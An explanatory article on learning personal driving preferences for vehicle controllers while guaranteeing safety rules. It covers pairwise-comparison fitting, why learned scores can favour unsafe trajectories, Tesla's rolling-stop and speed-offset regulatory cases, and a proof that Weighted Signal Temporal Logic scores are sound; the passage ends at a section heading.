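# Learning Personal Preferences with Safety Guarantees for Controllers

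## How a personal preference becomes something a controller optimises

Preference learning for controllers is a set of methods for making a machine, such as a car or a walking robot, behave the way a particular person likes. The person answers questions about examples of the machine's behaviour. An algorithm turns the answers into a scoring function, and the machine's control software looks for behaviour that scores well. People sometimes like driving that breaks traffic rules, so part of the research concerns guarantees, which are mathematical statements that the machine will obey fixed safety rules whatever its user prefers.

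A controller is the program that computes what a machine does next. In a car, it sets the acceleration and steering angle, usually several times a second. To plan ahead, it needs a model of the system, which is a set of equations that predict the next state (position, heading, speed) from the current state and the control input. Running a sequence of inputs through the model produces a trajectory, which describes what the car would do over time.

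*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setup for a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Every quarter of a second, the controller plans ten seconds ahead, searching for the sequence of inputs with the lowest total cost. It carries out only the first input, then plans again from wherever the car is, a scheme called receding-horizon control. The designer has to define the cost, and that definition can include a personal preference.

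### Why designers personalise, and why copying the driver falls short

People can drive the same road in many ways without breaking the rules. Some brake early and leave a long gap, which others find tiresome. A practical reason to cater to these preferences is that drivers who dislike an assistance system will override it or switch it off.

A driving-simulator study, *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio et al., 2026), gives this argument some support. In it, 43 regular users of driver assistance drove a curvy rural road with a system that controls speed. The standard version did not retain the driver's corrections. The adaptive version blended the driver's pedal corrections into its speed profile after each drive and carried over changes to the set speed. With the adaptive version, an intervention was active for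 22.97% of driving time, down from 54.68%, and mean satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Everyone drove the standard version first, so practice may account for some of the gain. The adaptive version also learned from accidental interventions, which drivers found irritating to undo.

A car can be personalised by recording how its owner drives and imitating that, but the owner may prefer a different style as a passenger. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with fifteen people, who drove in a simulator and returned later as passengers. They experienced four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's, and their own, without knowing that theirs was included. Nine of the fifteen preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and overall the preferred style was significantly more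 defensive than the participant's own. On each task, between 80% and 93% chose the style they *believed* was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% had misidentified it.

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, which tested 32 people in a more realistic simulator with a moving platform. Most preferred a passive driving style to a replay of their own driving. The passive style cornered gently and responded clearly to oncoming traffic. Only 18% distinctly recognised the replay as theirs. How much people liked a style also depended on driving conditions. The mean relaxation rating for the sporty style fell from 0.50 in dry weather to 0.06 in rain.

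Findings in the wider literature are mixed. Haselberger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people did prefer their own style, and Schwager and colleagues also call the research inconclusive. Both replay studies used small samples and offered only a few ready-made styles, so they don't show what each person would have picked with a free choice. Their results still suggest that a recording of someone's driving is weak evidence of how that person wants to be driven, and the alternative is to ask them.

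### From answers to a score

Users usually express their preferences through pairwise comparisons. They watch two trajectories, often as short simulated videos, and say which they prefer. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024) asked each of eight participants to compare fifty such pairs in each of two driving scenarios. They kept only pairs whose trajectories differed enough for a person to see the difference. They report that even fifty pairs could be overwhelming.

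The software stores each pair with the winner marked. An algorithm then fits a function *u* that gives every trajectory a score, so that winners tend to score higher than losers. This function is the learned objective. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest and most common version, in which the designer picks measurable features of a trajectory, such as speed or distance to other cars, and the score is a weighted sum of them, with the weights learned from the person's choices.

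People do not answer with perfect consistency, especially when two options are nearly as good as each other, so the fitting step needs a model of how scores give rise to answers. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also underlies rating systems for chess players:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

Suppose u(A) = 2 and u(B) = 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the probability that the person picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or roughly 0.73. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. If the gap is zero, the person is equally likely to pick either option, and if it is 3, they pick the higher-scoring option about 95% of the time.

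Fitting uses this formula to find a scoring function from the user's recorded answers. The usual method, described in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), is to take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each answer, add these up, and adjust the scoring function until the total is as small as possible. Answers that are less probable under the model add more to the total. With the scores above, an answer of "A" adds 0.31, while an answer of "B" adds 1.31.

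Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, instead keep a set of candidate weights, all equally probable at the start. After each answer, they multiply each candidate's probability by the probability that candidate assigned to the answer, then rescale the results to sum to one. For example, if one of two candidates assigns "A" a probability of 0.73 and the other assigns it 0.27, a single answer of "A" moves the candidates' probabilities from 50–50 to 73–27. A second answer to which they again assign 0.73 and 0.27 moves them to about 88–12.

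Tracking uncertainty in this way also helps with choosing the next question, though a mathematically neat question can be a bad one to ask a person. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car whose user is known only to like merging at somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Splitting the range in half would mean asking whether the user prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph, which nobody could answer. Their method favours questions that are informative and that the person can answer with confidence.

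In the last step, the planner searches for the trajectory that maximises the score (or minimises its negative, a cost). Mo and colleagues demonstrate the whole chain in simulation. Their cost has three personal terms, for lost speed, motion sickness and harsh acceleration, each with an initial weight of one third. The weight on collision risk is fixed rather than learned. They simulate passengers with formulas that produce an "emotion score" during each trip, and the software treats the trip with the higher average score as the preferred one.

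After 256 simulated trips with Alice, a passenger who cares only about speed and does not easily get carsick, the weight on speed had risen to 0.865. The car's mean speed on test trips rose from 17.34 to 18.81 m/s. Bob, who minds sickness, was simulated with the same low susceptibility to it. His weight on sickness reached 0.806, and the car gave him a slightly less sickening ride at almost the same speed. The mean emotion score improved in seven of the nine combinations of passenger and susceptibility.

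The learned weights do not reliably describe the passenger. When Mo and colleagues made Bob highly prone to sickness, the learned weight on sickness was only 0.027, compared with 0.423 on acceleration, although the formula for his emotions had not changed. Acceleration causes later sickness, so quite different splits of the weight between the two can fit similar answers.

### Other kinds of feedback

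A ranking extends the pairwise comparison to a longer list. Ordering three trajectories settles three pairs at once, but the question is harder to answer. In a demonstration, the person produces a trajectory by driving the car or guiding the robot arm. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) points out that nobody gives them an explicit set of options to choose from. In a correction, the person changes something the machine is already doing, for instance by pushing the arm. Metz and colleagues add numerical ratings and descriptions, which attach a value to a whole class of situations.

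A demonstration carries a lot of information because it shows what the person would do at every moment, whereas a single pairwise answer carries at most one bit, as Bıyık and colleagues note. But demonstrations are also noisy. The thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) explains that this is because robots are awkward to operate remotely, they may have many joints to control at once, and people have cognitive limits. The driving studies add that even a perfectly executed demonstration may show the wrong style.

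*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares how far each kind of feedback narrows down the possible weights. It treats all feedback as comparisons between trajectories. For example, it takes a demonstration to mean that the demonstrated trajectory is at least as good as every alternative. With a budget of five queries, demonstrations left the smallest set of weights consistent with the data. With unlimited data, asking people to compare trajectories left the smallest set, because comparisons can rank any trajectory against any other. The analysis assumes that people never make mistakes, which makes demonstrations in particular look more informative than they would be in practice. If a car's owner will answer a few dozen questions at most, neither case quite applies. Bıyık and colleagues argue for using demonstrations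 first to get a rough estimate of the weights, then comparisons to refine it.

### A running example

The example from here on is a car approaching a pedestrian under two safety rules. A safety rule is a requirement that every acceptable trajectory must meet, whatever the user prefers. The car must stay at least 2 m from the pedestrian and must never exceed 8 m/s. For each rule, the margin measures how much room a trajectory leaves before breaking it. The margin is the minimum distance minus 2 m for the first rule, and 8 m/s minus the top speed for the second. A negative margin means that the trajectory breaks the rule.

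| Trajectory | Minimum distance | Top speed | Distance margin | Speed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 m | 5 m/s | 1 | 3 |
| B | 5 m | 7 m/s | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 m | 4 m/s | −1 | 4 |

The user has compared A with B and prefers A. Nobody has ever shown the user C.

### Three demands on a method

Karagulle and colleagues ask three things of any preference-learning method for a safety-critical machine: expressivity, safety, and usability in control design.

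Expressivity means that the model can represent what people actually like. A weighted sum of smooth terms can fail to do this. Zoey, one of the simulated passengers of Mo and colleagues, likes speed until her motion sickness reaches 1 on a ten-point scale, when her emotion score collapses. When Zoey was highly prone to sickness, the learned controller crossed that threshold in one of four test trips, and her average score over the four fell from 0.746 to −33.250. The weights could represent sickness as bad but could not set a strict limit on it.

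Karagulle and colleagues use "safety" to mean that the model must prefer a trajectory that follows the rules to one that breaks them, even if the training data contain hardly any trajectories that break them. Their example is the rolling stop. Drivers sometimes prefer to creep past a stop sign, but this is illegal, so an automated car has to stop anyway. The guarantee has to hold with scarce data because realistic examples of dangerous driving are hard to get, and a designer may have shown the user none at all, as with trajectory C.

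Usability in control design means that the learned model fits into controller synthesis, the step that computes control inputs from a model of the system, an objective and a formal statement of the rules. Some preference models fit badly, such as a baseline in the same study, a classifier that takes two trajectories and predicts which one is preferred. A planner searching through endless possible trajectories needs a number for each one, and the classifier doesn't provide it. The classifier can also prefer the first of three trajectories to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A Bradley-Terry model avoids both problems by giving each trajectory a score, and Mo and colleagues use that score directly in a planner. Karagulle and colleagues also want synthesis to be "correct by construction", meaning that the procedure that produces the controller also establishes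 that it obeys the rules.

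## Why a learned preference can make a controller unsafe

A controller can break a safety rule even when every part of it works as designed. Suppose the model of the car is accurate and the planner always finds the trajectory with the highest score. If the learned objective gives its highest score to a trajectory like C, which passes the pedestrian at 1 m, the planner will choose C. The argument that this could really happen has four premises:

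1. People sometimes prefer behaviour that breaks a rule, or cannot tell that it is unsafe.
2. The comparisons they answer contain few unsafe trajectories, or none.
3. Many scoring functions fit the same answers but disagree about trajectories that nobody has compared.
4. A planner picks the trajectories with the highest scores, including any whose scores are too high by mistake.

A learned preference can make a controller unsafe in two ways. If a user wants the car to creep past stop signs, a score that captures that wish is dangerous, and learning it more accurately makes the danger worse. Even if the user has no such wish, the car can be unsafe, because the user's answers don't determine the scores of unsafe trajectories and the planner picks the trajectory with the highest score.

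### When drivers want what the rules forbid

One case of the first kind comes from Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. In October 2020 Tesla gave a limited group of early users a version that could make rolling stops. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), submitted to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the function. At a junction where every approach has a stop sign, the car could drive through at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping. The driver first had to enable this in the profile settings. The software then checked that there were no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, that visibility was sufficient, and that no road at the junction had a limit above 30 mph. If any check failed, the car came to a full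 stop.

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function. It then recalled all 53,822 cars that had the software and disabled the function by a remote update. Tesla knew of no collision or injury connected with rolling stops. NHTSA's acknowledgement, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), states that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash.

Tesla's engineers wrote these profiles and conditions by hand. No algorithm inferred from anyone's answers that they liked rolling stops, so the case shows a conflict between a preference and a rule rather than a failure of learning. Tesla catered to the preference for over a year. It gave no figure for how many drivers had switched the function on, so the recall is weak evidence about how common the preference is. The engineers had tried to confine rolling stops to empty junctions, but the rule required the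 cars to stop whether or not a particular rolling stop was risky.

In 2025, regulators again looked into a driver-selected setting. Tesla had added a profile called Mad Max, which it said offered "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than its Hurry profile (Engadget, *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*). Shepardson (2025) reported in October that NHTSA had asked Tesla for information after social media posts about cars exceeding the speed limit in this mode.

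European regulators had more leverage, because they had to decide whether to allow the system at all. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026. The system included a setting called Speed Offset that let a driver tell the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which means 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Sweden's transport administration opposed EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the function. According to *自动驾驶可以超速？* (周, 2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, the agency argued that letting an automated system systematically exceed the limit could weaken the law and reduce the promised safety benefit of automation.

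In September the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, took the same position. Its *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on EU governments to reject the offset and a second speed function. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom, the second function adapts the car's speed to other traffic when the system is unsure of the limit.

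Tesla then asked RDW to approve a tighter version. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW agreed in November. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) that the offset now also returns to zero each time the car starts, and that Germany had made the 10% cap one of its conditions for supporting approval. EU member states may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

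Under the new cap a driver can still choose 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, so the cap is a compromise on how far a driver's preference can exceed the speed limit. Because engineers set these options by hand, there is a visible maximum that a regulator can dispute and lower, whereas a learned objective has no such maximum unless its designer builds one in.

People can also choose an unsafe trajectory without meaning to. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, point out that methods for learning from human feedback generally assume that users prefer and demonstrate safe options. They warn that this assumption can be dangerous or even fatal when users cannot reliably judge safety. Trajectory C, for example, has the lowest top speed of the three, so someone watching a short video might take it for the most careful drive and overlook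 how close the car comes to the pedestrian.

### Comparisons without unsafe examples

Designers may deliberately leave unsafe trajectories out of the training data. In the study by Karagulle and colleagues described in the previous section, all hundred trajectories in each scenario obeyed the traffic rule, so participants chose only between safe options. A model trained on such answers will still evaluate an unsafe trajectory. Karagulle and colleagues checked how one such model would evaluate unsafe trajectories, using the stop-sign scenario and one participant's answers.

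They built a hundred test pairs, each with one simulated trajectory that broke the stop rule and one that obeyed it, and counted how often each learned model ranked the safe trajectory higher. The three models were a Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of features, the pairwise support vector machine mentioned earlier, and their own method, which builds the score from a logical statement of the traffic rule. In a second round, they added fifty of the pairs to the training data and tested on the other fifty.

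| Method | Safe choices after training on 50 safe pairs only | Safe choices after adding 50 safe-unsafe pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 31% | 100% |
| Logic-based method | 100% | 100% |

Before they were given any unsafe examples, both standard methods did worse than the roughly 50% expected from a coin toss. This participant's preferences among safe stops therefore seem to have biased the methods towards not stopping. A preference for late or gentle braking might have this effect, but Karagulle and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

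Both standard methods had the information they needed. Their input for each trajectory summarised how it varied at different frequencies and included a number for how far it satisfied or violated the traffic rule, with negative values for violations. Among trajectories that all obey the rule, that number measures only the margin by which they obey it. A person may well prefer a smaller margin, and a model that learns this preference has no basis for treating negative values differently.

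The logic-based method scores 100% by construction, because its weights can change the size of a score but never its sign, so the test is informative only about the other two methods. The exact percentages don't mean much, since they come from one participant and one scenario. A participant who liked early, complete stops might have produced a Bradley-Terry model that got most of the pairs right, but only by luck, because nothing in the training data required it.

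### How one answer fits many scores

The running example makes it possible to follow this extrapolation by hand. Let the score be a weighted sum of the two margins:

score = (distance weight × distance margin) + (speed weight × speed margin)

The score ranks A (margins 1 and 3) above B (3 and 1), as the user did, whenever the speed weight is larger than the distance weight. A wide range of weights meets this condition, and the score of the unsafe trajectory C (−1 and 4) varies greatly across that range.

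| Weights (distance, speed) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Probability the model gives to the user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.2) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.60 |
| (1, 1.5) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.73 |
| (1, 5) | 16 | 8 | 19 | 0.9997 |

With weights (1, 5), C scores highest, so the planner drives within 1 m of the pedestrian. With (1, 1.5), A scores highest, but C still scores above B, which is safe. If A were blocked, for example by a parked van, the planner would again choose the unsafe trajectory, C. C scores below both safe trajectories only when the speed weight is less than four thirds of the distance weight.

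The last column is more worrying because fitting favours weights that make the user's answer probable, and here the dangerous weights make it most probable. A method that keeps several candidate weights has the same problem. If (1, 1.5) and (1, 5) start out equally probable, the user's answer changes their probabilities to 42% and 58%.

Weights that fit well need not be dangerous, because multiplying both weights by a hundred also makes the user's answer more probable and leaves the ranking unchanged. But in this example, an ordinary fitting procedure does move toward dangerous weights. Suppose it starts from equal weights and improves them in small steps. A has 2 less distance margin than B and 2 more speed margin, so each step lowers the distance weight by as much as it raises the speed weight. When the weights reach (0.5, 1.5), the model gives the user's answer a probability of 0.88, and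 the scores of A, B and C are 5, 3 and 5.5. C now scores higher than A, although nobody has given the software any feedback about C.

More comparisons between safe trajectories can help. For example, suppose a trajectory D stays 3 m away and reaches 6 m/s, which gives it margins of 1 and 2. D beats B exactly when the speed weight is more than twice the distance weight, which is also when C beats A. If a user answers consistently, choosing B over D therefore rules out the weights that put C first.

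If a user chooses D, every weighted sum that fits this answer ranks C highest, and further comparisons of safe trajectories cannot change that. The user has only shown a willingness to give up some distance for a lower speed while the car stays at least 3 m away. The weighted sum applies the same trade-off at 1 m, where the user may feel differently. A score that fell steeply below 2 m would fit the same answers, so the answers are not enough to choose between the two scores. This part of the problem comes from the shape of the scoring function, which the designer chose before collecting any answers.

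### What maximising does to errors

A real planner chooses among far more than three trajectories, and the more it compares, the more it tends to overrate the one it picks. If all the trajectories are equally good and their learned scores have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, a trajectory picked at random has an expected error of zero. But the highest-scoring of ten is overrated by about 1.5 points on average, and the highest-scoring of a thousand by about 3.2. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

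Errors in a learned score are not independent in this way, since similar trajectories get similar scores, so the effect would usually be smaller than these figures suggest. However, the errors tend to be largest for trajectories unlike any in the training data, which makes those trajectories the most likely to get scores that are far too high. When designers leave unsafe examples out of the training data, the score is least reliable for unsafe trajectories, where mistakes are most harmful.

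Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) gave this problem a precise form in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A reward in their setting plays the role of a score here. They compare two quantities. The error is the average difference between the learned and the true reward over the data, as a fraction of the true reward's range. The regret measures how bad the resulting behaviour is by the true reward:

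regret = (best achievable value − value achieved) / (best achievable value − worst achievable value)

A regret of 0 means that the optimiser found the best possible behaviour, and a regret of 1 means that it found the worst. Fluri and colleagues prove that a small error in the learned reward ensures a small regret if the data cover every possible situation and action and the error is small enough for those data. But they also prove that for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a learned reward can achieve that error and still lead to high regret.

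Suppose that one in every thousand trajectories in the data passes too close to the pedestrian, and that this is the worst thing the car can do by the true score. A learned score could be exactly right about the other 999 and overrate the close pass by slightly more than 1, the full range of the score. Its average error would be only about 0.001, but a planner that maximised it would choose the close pass every time, with a regret of 1. To rule this out, the average error would have to be below 0.001, or below one in a million if close passes were that rare in the data. If the data contained no close passes, even a learned score with zero average error could lead to a regret of 1.

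The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a score with low error can still be harmful, but not how often ordinary fitting produces such a score. The stop-sign test is some evidence that this happens in practice. In that test, the support vector machine matched 76% of the participant's own choices in the training data but ranked the unsafe trajectory higher in 69% of the test pairs.

Fluri and colleagues also consider penalising the optimiser for straying far from a reference behaviour, a common precaution that language model developers use when training on human feedback. The penalty reduces how strongly the optimiser maximises the learned reward, but similar mismatches between error and regret remain possible.

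### Drive My Way, where safety is one term of three

The same trade-offs appear in current research on personalised driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, start from a neural network that takes in camera images and written instructions and produces driving commands. They recorded thirty people driving in the simulator CARLA, so that the system could learn individual habits. They also trained it to respond to instructions such as "I'm in a rush". For the instructions, the training reward at each moment is a weighted sum:

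reward = (safety weight × safety) + (efficiency weight × efficiency) + (comfort weight × comfort)

The safety term is 1 if the time to collision is above a threshold and 0 if it is below. The time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if nothing changed. The efficiency term gets closer to 1 as the car approaches a preferred speed, and the comfort term is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits.

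A language model proposes the weights, thresholds and preferred speed for each instruction, within preset bounds, and human experts then refine them. These weights serve the same purpose as weights learned from pairwise comparisons. An aggressive instruction raises the efficiency weight and the preferred speed, and loosens the time-to-collision threshold. The instruction therefore changes both what counts as safe and how much weight safety gets relative to other goals.

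Wang and colleagues also trained a comparison version with fixed weights of 0.35 for safety, 0.35 for efficiency and 0.30 for comfort. Even with these balanced weights, the sum can favour the wrong action. Suppose the car in front brakes suddenly. Braking hard keeps the time to collision above the threshold, but it breaks the comfort limit and slows the car below its preferred speed. If the efficiency term falls to 0.5, hard braking earns 0.35 + 0.175 + 0 = 0.525. Carrying on smoothly at the preferred speed earns 0 + 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65. Training also counts later rewards, which may make braking score higher overall, but the formula does not guarantee this.

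The researchers tested both versions on a standard set of simulated routes, ending a route as soon as the car collided with anything.

| Instruction | Success rate with fixed weights | Success rate with adapted weights | Efficiency score with adapted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 71.05% | 71.56% | 237.06 |
| Neutral | 70.63% | 70.95% | 244.98 |
| Aggressive | 70.97% | 67.36% | 281.56 |

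With fixed weights, the instruction barely changed the success rate, even though it still changed the time-to-collision threshold. When the weights also adapted, an aggressive instruction lowered the success rate by 4.2 percentage points and raised the efficiency score by almost 19% compared with a conservative one. Results for individual drivers varied more. In the emergency-braking scenario, adding an aggressive instruction lowered the overall driving score of one driver's profile from 95.10 to 84.02, while the scores of three other profiles fell by less than 2 points each.

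Wang and colleagues regard the overall loss as small, and by their measures it is. Under aggressive instructions, the system still did slightly better than the network they started from, which succeeded on 65.83% of routes, so the safety term probably helped. Success rates mix collisions with other failures, and all of the driving was simulated. Still, the experiment gives a rough estimate of how much a preference can reduce reliability in a design of this type. When asked to hurry, the car drove faster but somewhat less reliably.

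### Would a simpler fix be enough?

In the stop-sign test, adding fifty pairs with unsafe trajectories to the training data raised the support vector machine's accuracy from 31% to 100%. But the test had only fifty pairs, and a classifier that fails on 5.8% of such pairs would still get them all right one time in twenty. A planner may search thousands of trajectories, and a single one that the model wrongly prefers can lead to an unsafe choice. Karagulle and colleagues add that their unsafe trajectories came from a simulator and may not be realistic, and that neither standard method ensures the right choice for an arbitrary pair.

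The effect of adding questions also depends on who answers them. The participant in this test had compared only safe trajectories. The traffic rule determined the winner in the added pairs. A real user who likes rolling stops would have picked the other trajectory, and more data would then have reinforced the illegal preference. The designer can avoid this by labelling the pairs according to the rule, but that requires a version of the rule that a computer can check. A designer who has one can build it into the controller directly instead of relying on a model to learn it from examples.

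Another reply is that a human driver supervises the car and can always step in. The Dutch authority, RDW, takes this position on Tesla's system, which it describes as an assistance system whose driver remains responsible and must always stay in control. Some evidence supports this reply. By June 2026, about 40,000 cars in the Netherlands had covered roughly 24 million km with the system without a serious accident, according to Dutch figures that 周 cites. But that distance is too short to reveal much about fatal crashes, which happen only a few times per billion kilometres in western Europe.

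American regulators have been less sure that supervision works. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.88 million Teslas. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Most concern cars that drove through red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. In some, the car appeared to change into an oncoming lane with little notice or opportunity for the driver to intervene. That December the agency asked Tesla, in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), whether an attentive driver could adequately respond. Electrek (2026) reported in February that Tesla was on its second deadline extension.

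Neither NHTSA document connects the incidents with a driving profile, so the documents are evidence about supervision in general, not about personalised settings. Supervision has a further weakness when the controller follows the supervising driver's own learned preference, because drivers intervene when the car does something they don't want. Someone who chose a fast profile, or whose answers taught the car to roll through stop signs, has no reason to brake when the car drives that way.

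A better proposal, which works under the right conditions, is to subtract a large fixed penalty from the score of any trajectory that breaks a rule, meaning its margin is negative. With weights of (1, 5), C leads A by 3 points, so any penalty above 3 puts A back in first place. If learning continues and the weights become (1, 50), C leads by 48 points and a penalty of 10 is too small. A designer who picks the penalty before the weights are known can therefore set it too low. The remedy is to bound the part of the score that reflects preferences. If that part always lies between 0 and 10, a penalty of more than 10 places every unsafe trajectory below every safe one, whatever the user has answered.

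Designers often avoid this version because many planners improve a trajectory in small steps, and a sudden drop in the score gives them no slope to follow. A common substitute is a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, which barely penalises small violations. Suppose every metre closer to the pedestrian gains 5 points, and the penalty is 100 times the square of the shortfall in metres. The best trajectory then passes 2.5 cm inside the 2 m limit. Raising the factor to 1,000 reduces this to 2.5 mm, but no finite factor reduces it to zero. The designer can compensate by requiring slightly more than 2 m, provided the preference term cannot grow enough to use up the extra margin.

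Uncertainty weakens even a fixed penalty. If the planner maximises the average score over possible outcomes, a 1% chance of breaking the rule lowers the score by only 1% of the penalty. With a penalty of 100 points, that is 1 point, which a user's preference for speed can outweigh if it is strong enough. The designer then has to decide how much risk a preference can justify, or remove the rule from the score and impose it as a constraint.

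## What it means for a learned objective to be sound

A designer can also build the score out of the safety rules themselves, so that learning changes how it ranks the safe trajectories but can never lift an unsafe one above them. This requires a property called soundness. A learned objective is sound if two things hold for every trajectory and for every value that the learned parameters can take:

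- If the score is positive, the trajectory meets the rules.
- If the score is negative, the trajectory violates them.

Because the definition of soundness covers every trajectory, tests can disprove soundness by finding a single unsafe trajectory with a positive score, but they cannot prove it. Proving it requires a mathematical argument, with the rules written in a form that a computer can evaluate.

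Soundness is separate from predictive accuracy, which is the share of a user's choices that the score predicts. In their driving study, Karagulle and colleagues measured accuracy for two versions of their logic-based method, which search for the weights in different ways, and for the two standard methods, averaging over eight participants and ten random splits of each person's answers. At the stop sign, the logic-based versions predicted 77.0% and 72.4% of the choices held back for testing, the support vector machine 76.7% and the Bradley-Terry model 75.7%. Despite this similar accuracy, the two standard methods put the unsafe trajectory first in more than half of the safety test. A score can also be sound without being able to predict preferences. For example, a score that gives 1 to every trajectory that obeys the rules and −1 to every other is sound, but it cannot predict which of two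 trajectories a user prefers when both obey the rules.

### Writing the rules as formulas

Signal Temporal Logic (STL), introduced in 2004, is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its simplest formulas are predicates, which require some function of the current state to be at least zero. The running example uses two, "distance − 2 ≥ 0" and "8 − speed ≥ 0". Operators combine predicates into larger formulas.

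STL also has a standard measure called robustness, which is the amount by which a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. The robustness of a predicate is the value of its function, and each operator combines the robustness of its parts by its own rule.

| Formula | Meaning | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| not P | P does not hold | the score of P with its sign reversed |
| P and Q | both hold | the smaller of the two scores |
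| P or Q | at least one holds | the larger of the two scores |
| always P | P holds at every moment in a time window | the smallest score of P in the window |
| eventually P | P holds at some moment in the window | the largest score of P in the window |
| P until Q | Q holds at some moment in the window, and P holds up to then | for each moment, the smaller of Q's score there and P's lowest score so far; then the largest of these results |

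The rule for the car and the pedestrian is "always (distance − 2 ≥ 0) and always (8 − speed ≥ 0)". Suppose trajectory A has distances of 6, 4, 3 and 5 m at four successive moments. The distance predicate scores 4, 2, 1 and 3, and "always" takes the minimum, 1, which is the distance margin from the earlier table. The speed margin of A is 3, so the whole formula scores min(1, 3) = 1.

"Until" is useful when an obligation ends with an event. In Karagulle and colleagues' pedestrian scenario, a car that has not yet reached an occupied crossing must stay short of it until the pedestrian has left. The car must also keep to a speed limit.

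Robustness is sound, but it has no parameters to learn from a user's preferences. Trajectory B scores min(3, 1) = 1, the same as A, although the user prefers A. *Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) gives a similar example with time. If a task has a deadline, a trajectory that does it early and one that does it at the last moment can have the same robustness, even if the user strongly prefers the early one.

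### Adding weights

Mehdipour and colleagues therefore extended the language to Weighted STL (WSTL), which attaches a positive weight to each part of an "and" or "or", and to each moment in the window of an "always" or "eventually". The weights affect a trajectory's score but not whether it satisfies the formula.

Karagulle and colleagues use the simplest version, in which each weight multiplies the score of its part before the minimum or maximum:

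score of (P and Q) = min(w₁ × score of P, w₂ × score of Q)

score of (P or Q) = max(w₁ × score of P, w₂ × score of Q)

"Always" and "eventually" work the same way, with one weight per moment. A weight valuation is a choice of numbers for all the weights. If every weight is 1, the score is ordinary robustness.

A small example from Karagulle and colleagues has both kinds of weight. The formula requires that at one of four moments, one quantity is at most 0 while another is at least 0. Without weights, the four moments score −1, 1, 1 and 2. The formula's score is the highest of these, which is 2, from the last moment. Weights of 1 and 2 on the two predicates change the four scores to −1, 1, 2 and 2. Weights of 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2 on the moments then change them to −1.5, 0.3, 6 and 2.4, so the formula now scores 6, from the third moment. The weights change the formula's score and which moment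 determines it, but they don't change the sign of any score.

### Why the sign never changes

This holds for all formulas and all positive weights. The proof starts at the predicates and works upwards:

1. A predicate has no weight, so its weighted and unweighted scores are the same number.
2. "Not" reverses the sign of both scores, so if they agreed before, they still agree.
3. Multiplying by a positive weight leaves a positive number positive, a negative number negative and zero at zero.
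4. A minimum is positive if all its inputs are positive, negative if at least one is negative, and zero otherwise. Its sign therefore depends only on the signs of the inputs, which the weights have not changed. This covers "and" and "always".
5. A maximum is positive if at least one input is positive, negative if all are negative, and zero otherwise. This covers "or" and "eventually".
6. "Until" is a maximum of minimums, so the previous steps cover it too.

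Every formula is built from finitely many such steps, so its weighted score has the same sign as its robustness. Positive robustness means the formula is satisfied, because a positive predicate score means the predicate holds, a positive minimum means all the parts hold, and a positive maximum means at least one does. By the same reasoning, negative robustness means the formula is violated.

The proof does not depend on where the weights came from, so the score is equally sound whether they came from fifty careful answers, fifty careless ones or a random number generator.

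Mehdipour and colleagues state a more general result that designers can use to check other ways of combining scores. Their weighted score is sound if and only if the combining functions are "sign-consistent". Unless the input in question is zero, the result must have the same sign as the smallest input for "and" and "always", and the same sign as the largest input for "or" and "eventually". The weighted sum from the previous section fails this test because, with weights of 1 and 1.2, it gave trajectory C a score of 3.8 even though C's smallest margin is −1.

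### The running example with a weighted minimum

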